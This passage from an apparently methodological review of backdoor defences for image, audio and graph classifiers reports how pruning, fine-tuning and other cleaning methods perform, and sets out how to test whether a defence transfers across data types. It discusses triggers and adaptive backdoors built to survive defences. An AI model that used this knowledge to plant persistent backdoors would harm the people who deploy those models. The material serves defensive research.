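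The tests used graph convolutional networks (GCNs) with three targets and 5% to 10% clean data. Two of the five datasets were MNIST and CIFAR-10, converted into graphs whose nodes represent patches of similar pixels.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after heavy pruning | Average ASR at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST as graphs | 90% | below 40% | above 90% |
| CIFAR-10 as graphs | 52% | about 38% | above 80% |
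| ENZYMES | 56% | below 35% | above 80% |
| Two Reddit datasets | 49% and 56% | about half | above 80% |

No amount of pruning removed the backdoor and left the model usable. Fine-Pruning normally ends with fine-tuning, but Khan and colleagues describe fine-tuning first and pruning second, which may partly explain this. Their test is closer to pruning alone, which also lowered accuracy and left most backdoors working in Zhu and colleagues' image experiments. Their result is therefore weak evidence about Fine-Pruning in its usual form.

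Longer retraining helped with some GNNs that inspect chip designs for hidden malicious circuits. After 50 epochs on clean designs, the ASR was still 100% for all three models. After 200 epochs, as many as in the original training, it fell to zero for two models but stayed at 100% for the third. Each model had only five to eight test designs, so the true ASR could be substantial even where the measured ASR was zero. A user who can repeat the full training also has little need for someone else's model.

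### Node classification

Neither GraphNAD nor GCleaner offers evidence about node classification. The GraphNAD paper states in one passage that the method covers both node and graph classification, but its main experiments are on whole graphs, and it lists node prediction as an open problem in its limitations. Zhang and colleagues mention other methods for repairing node classifiers but object that these methods often need a lot of clean data.

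In node classification, the attacker attaches a trigger to a node to change that node's label. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) notes that such local changes can leave the overall structure of a social network almost intact. The paper's defence, PRAETORIAN, searches the graph for trigger nodes and the nodes they affect. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) lists three other defences: Prune, which the graph-classification papers borrow; OD, which filters out nodes that a separate model reconstructs badly; and RIGBD, which drops edges at random and looks for nodes whose predictions vary unusually. According to *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026), RIGBD then trains the model to be less confident in the suspected target label for those nodes.

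Someone who has only downloaded a model cannot use these methods, because they need the poisoned graph or control over training. Methods that look for poisoned training graphs, such as the explanation-based one in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024), have the same limitation. *DMGNN* (2024) also removes triggers from the data and does not repair the weights.

Moving a cleaning method from whole graphs to nodes would make it harder to be sure that the defender's clean data is really clean. A whole graph, such as a molecule, is a separate input that a defender can check and set aside. But in a two-layer GCN, the type of model used in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, a node's prediction depends on every node up to two edges away. If each node has 10 neighbours, that can be about 100 nodes, and a trigger attached to any of them could affect an example the defender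 believes to be clean.

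## Testing whether a defence carries over to a new data type

When a defence works on images but fails on speech or graphs, the new data type is only one possible cause. Published comparisons usually also change the network, the attack and the amount of clean data, so they cannot show which change made the defence fail.

### The main confound

In BackdoorMBTI, CLP greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a patch backdoor on images but had no effect on audio. However, Yu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for images and a much smaller network for audio, and they also used different attacks. CLP could therefore have failed on audio because of the data type, the network or the attacks.

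For methods that need clean data, the amount often changes as well, especially between images and graphs.

The choice of network alone can greatly change how well a defence works. Zhou and colleagues ran Fine-Pruning on three speech networks with the same ten commands, the same attacks, 10% poisoned data and 5% clean data. Every backdoor had an ASR above 97% before cleaning. The table gives the ASR after cleaning, followed by the clean accuracy, both in per cent.

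| Attack | ResNet | LSTM | Small convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the spectrogram | 25.20 / 44.64 | 82.06 / 81.40 | 69.41 / 66.71 |
| Ultrasonic tone | 7.81 / 28.71 | 97.21 / 51.42 | 86.33 / 69.36 |
| Style | 5.44 / 33.69 | 86.07 / 75.28 | 39.36 / 53.65 |

For the ultrasonic tone, the attack success rate was 7.81% on one network and 97.21% on another. Someone who compared a ResNet on images with an LSTM on speech could easily have attributed a gap like this to the speech data instead of the network. The defence did not succeed on the ResNet either, because the cleaned models recognised fewer than half of ordinary commands.

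### Fixing the claim

"The defence works on audio" can mean that the same code works with the same settings, or that the procedure works once someone has replaced a few parts and chosen new settings. It can also mean only that a new method built on the same idea works, as GraphNAD builds on NAD.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detector that needed little reworking for new types of data. The detector is a linear classifier that takes a model's weights as input, and the researchers applied it to vision, language and reinforcement-learning models. Because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, the method can sort the weights first to make different models comparable. But the classifier has to be trained on enough representative models, so a defender with a new kind of model must first collect or train them. A detector already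 trained on image models may not work on other kinds, even though the same training procedure does. The researchers also warn that a backdoor may be fundamentally hard to find in the weights of a model with far more capacity than its task requires.

A testable claim states the defence's settings, what the defender has and what counts as success. For example, "With default settings and 50 clean recordings per word, the defence brings the attack success rate below 10% in at least 90% of backdoored speech-command models, and lowers clean accuracy by no more than two percentage points." The tester should write the claim down before seeing any results, so that the threshold isn't chosen to fit them.

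### Crossing the data type with the network

To separate the effect of the data from that of the network, the tester can train each network on each type of data. Two networks and two data types give four combinations. The invented figures below show the ASR after cleaning in three possible situations.

| What causes the failure | ResNet, images | ResNet, spectrograms | Small network, images | Small network, spectrograms |
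|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 5% | 10% | 60% | 65% |
| The data type | 5% | 60% | 10% | 65% |
| Only the two together | 5% | 5% | 5% | 65% |

A typical published comparison gives results only for the ResNet on images and the small network on spectrograms. Those results are 5% and 65% in every row, so they fit all three explanations equally well.

Call the four results $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, from left to right. The average effects are

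$$\text{data type}=\frac{(B-A)+(D-C)}{2},\qquad \text{network}=\frac{(C-A)+(D-B)}{2}.$$

In the first row, the data type adds 5 points and the network adds 55. In the second row, these figures are reversed. The two effects always add up to $D-A$, the published gap of 60 points, but the gap alone does not show how much each contributes. In the last row, both averages are 30, which is misleading because neither change does harm by itself. The tester should therefore report all four results as well as the averages.

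A spectrogram is a grid of numbers, so an image network can process it after small changes. The tester can convert the pictures to greyscale, resize the pictures and spectrograms to the same dimensions, and give the network's first layer a single input channel. Using ten picture classes and ten spoken commands makes the tasks similar in size. The tester should also match the number of training examples per class, the share of poisoned data and the number of clean examples. Matching percentages alone is not enough, because 5% of a large collection may be thousands of examples and 5% of a small one only a few dozen.

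The attack also has to match across data types. Zhou and colleagues adapted the BadNets patch to audio by placing a white block at a fixed position in each recording's MFCCs, the condensed spectrogram their networks take as input. This makes the trigger nearly the same for images and audio, but the block may not correspond to any sound an attacker could play. The tester should therefore add attacks that suit real audio, such as an ultrasonic tone or a pitch shift, and report those results separately.

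Abad and colleagues recommend testing a defence against attacks that hide in different places. Adding several attacks that hide in the same place tells the tester little more. A WaNet warp, for example, is hard to see in the picture but stands out in the model's features. Adap-blend is easy to see in the picture but hard to find in the features, and Grond is hard to find in the picture, the features and the weights. Only 9 of the 183 papers in their survey report how stealthy the attacks were.

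This design only shows what happens when the data change but the network still processes them as images. Many audio systems use recurrent networks or read the waveform directly, so the tester should include at least one network of the kind that people use in practice.

Graphs are harder to test because an ordinary image network cannot take a molecule as input. A partial solution is to turn images into graphs, as Khan and colleagues did with MNIST and CIFAR-10. The tester can then compare a convolutional network on the original images with a GNN on the same images as graphs. The classes and the number of examples stay the same, but the network and the form of the input both change. A second comparison keeps the network fixed and changes the data, by testing the GNN on image graphs and then on molecules.

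### Controls

Each combination needs a backdoored model and a clean one, both with and without the defence.

| Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Whether the attack worked in the first place | The ASR, clean accuracy and robust accuracy after cleaning, or the detection rate |
| Never backdoored | How often the trigger misleads an ordinary model | The accuracy lost when there is nothing to remove, or the false-alarm rate |

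Results from the undefended backdoored model are needed as a baseline because attacks are stronger on some types of data than on others. If an attack starts with an ASR of 40% on audio and 99% on images, a defence that lowers both to 10% has cut ASR by 30 percentage points on audio and 89 on images. Running triggered inputs through the undefended clean model shows whether the trigger simply makes the input unrecognisable. BackdoorMBTI's results for background sounds leave this question open.

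A defence known to work on the new data type, such as GN-FT for speech or GraphNAD for graphs, is also a useful comparison. If it removes a backdoor that the image defence does not, then the backdoor could at least be removed. Abad and colleagues note that specialised defences are often more reliable in industry than very general ones.

The tester should record running times for both clean and backdoored models. Abad and colleagues found that some defences took longer on clean models, probably because they kept searching or checking when they found nothing unusual. Three of the defences they tested did not finish within ten hours. The tester should set a time limit in advance and count unfinished runs as failures, since leaving them out would make a slow defence look better than it is.

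### The same tuning budget

Image defences have default settings chosen on images, which puts them at a disadvantage when they are first run on audio. Abad and colleagues recommend either using the defaults for every defence or tuning each one with equal effort. It is worth doing both, because a defence that fails with its defaults may still work once tuned, which would show that the method carries over even though the settings don't. Tuning might cover 20 settings per defence and data type, with a fixed limit on computing time.

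A real user cannot tune a defence for attack success rate (ASR), so the tester must not either. The tester can instead use the strongest setting that lowers clean accuracy by no more than the amount stated in the claim. For CLP, that would be the lowest threshold that meets this condition. Choosing the setting with the highest clean accuracy doesn't work, because it favours settings that leave the model unchanged.

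### Repeats and sample size

The tester should train new backdoored models with different random seeds, target labels and trigger positions, then report the defence's result on each. Repeating the defence on one model would not show how much results vary between models. Testing that model on 10,000 triggered recordings would not show this either, although it would measure that model's attack success rate precisely.

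Suppose that a detector gives the correct verdict on 10 out of 10 models, all of them backdoored. If its true detection rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $p^{10}$. That is 35% for a detector that finds 90% of backdoors, and 11% for one that finds 80%. The usual 95% confidence interval extends down to the value at which the chance is 2.5%:

$$p^{10}=0.025,\qquad p=0.025^{1/10}\approx0.69.$$

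Detecting 10 out of 10 backdoored models is compatible with any detection rate from 69% to 100%. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, since ten coin flips would all be right only once in 1,024 attempts. But the result doesn't measure false alarms, because a program that calls every model backdoored would also score 10 out of 10.

If five of the ten models were backdoored and five were clean, a perfect score would still be consistent with a detection rate as low as 48% and a false-alarm rate as high as 52%. To show a detection rate of at least 90%, a detector would need to flag 36 out of 36 backdoored models. It would need 72 out of 72 to show 95%, and 368 out of 368 to show 99%.

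Differences between data types also need more models than most papers use. MM-BD detected all ten backdoored speech models but only seven of ten backdoored point-cloud models. If the two types were equally easy, the chance that all three misses would fall on point clouds is

$$\binom{10}{3}\Big/\binom{20}{3}=\frac{120}{1140}\approx0.105.$$

MM-BD missed three of the ten point-cloud models and none of the ten speech models. If the two types were equally hard, the chance that all three misses would fall on one type, whichever it was, would be 21%. The gap of 30 percentage points is therefore weak evidence that point clouds are harder. MM-BD would have had to miss five point-cloud models, and still no speech models, to bring this chance below 5%.

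### An adaptive attacker for each data type

The best design for a backdoor that survives a defence may depend on the data type, so the tester should put similar effort into an adaptive attack for each one. If the image model faces an adaptive attack and the audio model faces only ordinary ones, the defence may look better on audio just because none of the audio attacks were designed to beat it.

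The adaptive backdoor also has to work on an undefended model. If its attack success rate (ASR) is low before cleaning, or if it greatly reduces accuracy on clean inputs, a low ASR after cleaning is weak evidence for the defence. Even if a strong adaptive attack fails, a different one might succeed, so the tester should describe what the attacker knew and how many designs they tried.

### The Mean Absolute Difference Score

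Abad and colleagues measure consistency with the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS), which indicates how much a defence's ASR varies across datasets. For defence $d$, let $\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{(i)}$ be the ASR on dataset $i$ in experiment $e$, and let $\mu_{d,e}$ be its average over the $n$ datasets. With $E$ experiments, the score is

$$\text{MADS}_d=\frac{1}{E\,n}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{(i)}-\mu_{d,e}\Big|.$$

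A lower score means a more consistent ASR. With one experiment and two datasets, the score is half the difference between the two ASRs. The table applies this score to BackdoorMBTI's results for the patch attack on images and the blended-sound attack on audio.

| Defence | ASR, image | ASR, audio | Average | MADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 13.37% | 95.64% | 54.5% | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.49% | 0.26% | 1.9% | 1.6 |
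| None | 94.86% | 95.64% | 95.3% | 0.4 |

Applying no defence gets the best score, because the backdoor then works almost every time on both types of data. The score correctly reflects CLP's inconsistency, but it does not capture the fact that CLP also halved clean accuracy on images. Abad and colleagues intended the score for datasets tested under the same experimental settings. Here the network and the attack differ too, so CLP's score of 41.1 cannot be attributed to the data type alone.

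The same problem appears in their own image experiments. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the scores closest to zero. But the first two severely damaged clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB produced no result there, so its score can reflect only the datasets it ran on.

The highest possible score also depends on the number of datasets. With two, it is 50, when the ASR is 0% on one and 100% on the other. With three, it is 44.4. Scores are therefore comparable only when they cover the same datasets, and the ASR and clean accuracy on each dataset are worth checking before the score.

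### Toolkits

Toolkits with ready-made attacks and defences save a tester much of the work, but none of those below can run the whole test on images, audio and graphs.

TrojanZoo is a platform for image classification. *Backdoor Pony* (Mercier, Smolin and colleagues, 2023) counted 14 defences in it, including Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and ABS. TrojanZoo's current version, 2.0.3, still covers only images, and the latest code change recorded by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, was in August 2024.

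Backdoor Pony was the first toolkit to include audio and graphs. It has five defences: three for images, one for text and one for audio. For graphs it has two attacks but no defence, because Mercier and colleagues knew of none designed for graphs at the time. Its only defence that repairs a model, I-BAU, is available just for images, so testing whether such a defence carries over to another data type requires new code.

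BackdoorMBTI is more useful for this purpose. Its *Defenses* page lists nine methods, six of which run on images, text and audio. Of these six, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and CLP need only the trained model and perhaps some clean data. Neural Cleanse, MNTD and the detector FreeEagle are available only for images.

Yu and colleagues added video and contrastive learning (here, models that match images with text) to BackdoorMBTI in December 2024. They also expanded the toolkit to 22 models, including a vision transformer and the speech model HuBERT. The latest update they list is from June 2025. The toolkit's *Supported Tasks* page has no graph task, and the planned additions don't include graphs.

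Newer toolkits have not filled this gap:

| Toolkit | Data types | Defences | Suitability for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanZoo | Images | 14 | One data type only |
| Backdoor Pony | Images, text, audio, graphs | 5 | No model-level defence for audio or graphs |
| BackdoorMBTI | Images, text, audio, video, image–text pairs | 9 | Three cleaning methods for images, text and audio |
| BackdoorBench | Images | 32 | One data type only |
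| BackFed | Images, text | 17 | Mostly defences that act during shared training |
| BackdoorLLM | Text | 7 | Language models only |

Wu and colleagues published the expanded version of BackdoorBench in a journal in August 2025. *BackFed* (2025) covers federated learning, in which many participants train one model without pooling their data. Fifteen of its 17 defences combine the participants' updates more safely or look for suspicious ones. Someone who downloads the finished model cannot do either. *BackdoorLLM* (Li and colleagues, 2025) covers large language models.

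For images and audio, BackdoorMBTI is the best starting point, but a tester would still have to add the crossed combinations of data and network. Its versions of Fine-Pruning and CLP need batch normalisation, which standard transformers lack. Without further programming, a comparison that uses the same standard transformer on both data types could therefore include only fine-tuning. For graphs, the tester would have to combine Backdoor Pony's attacks with separate code for the defences.
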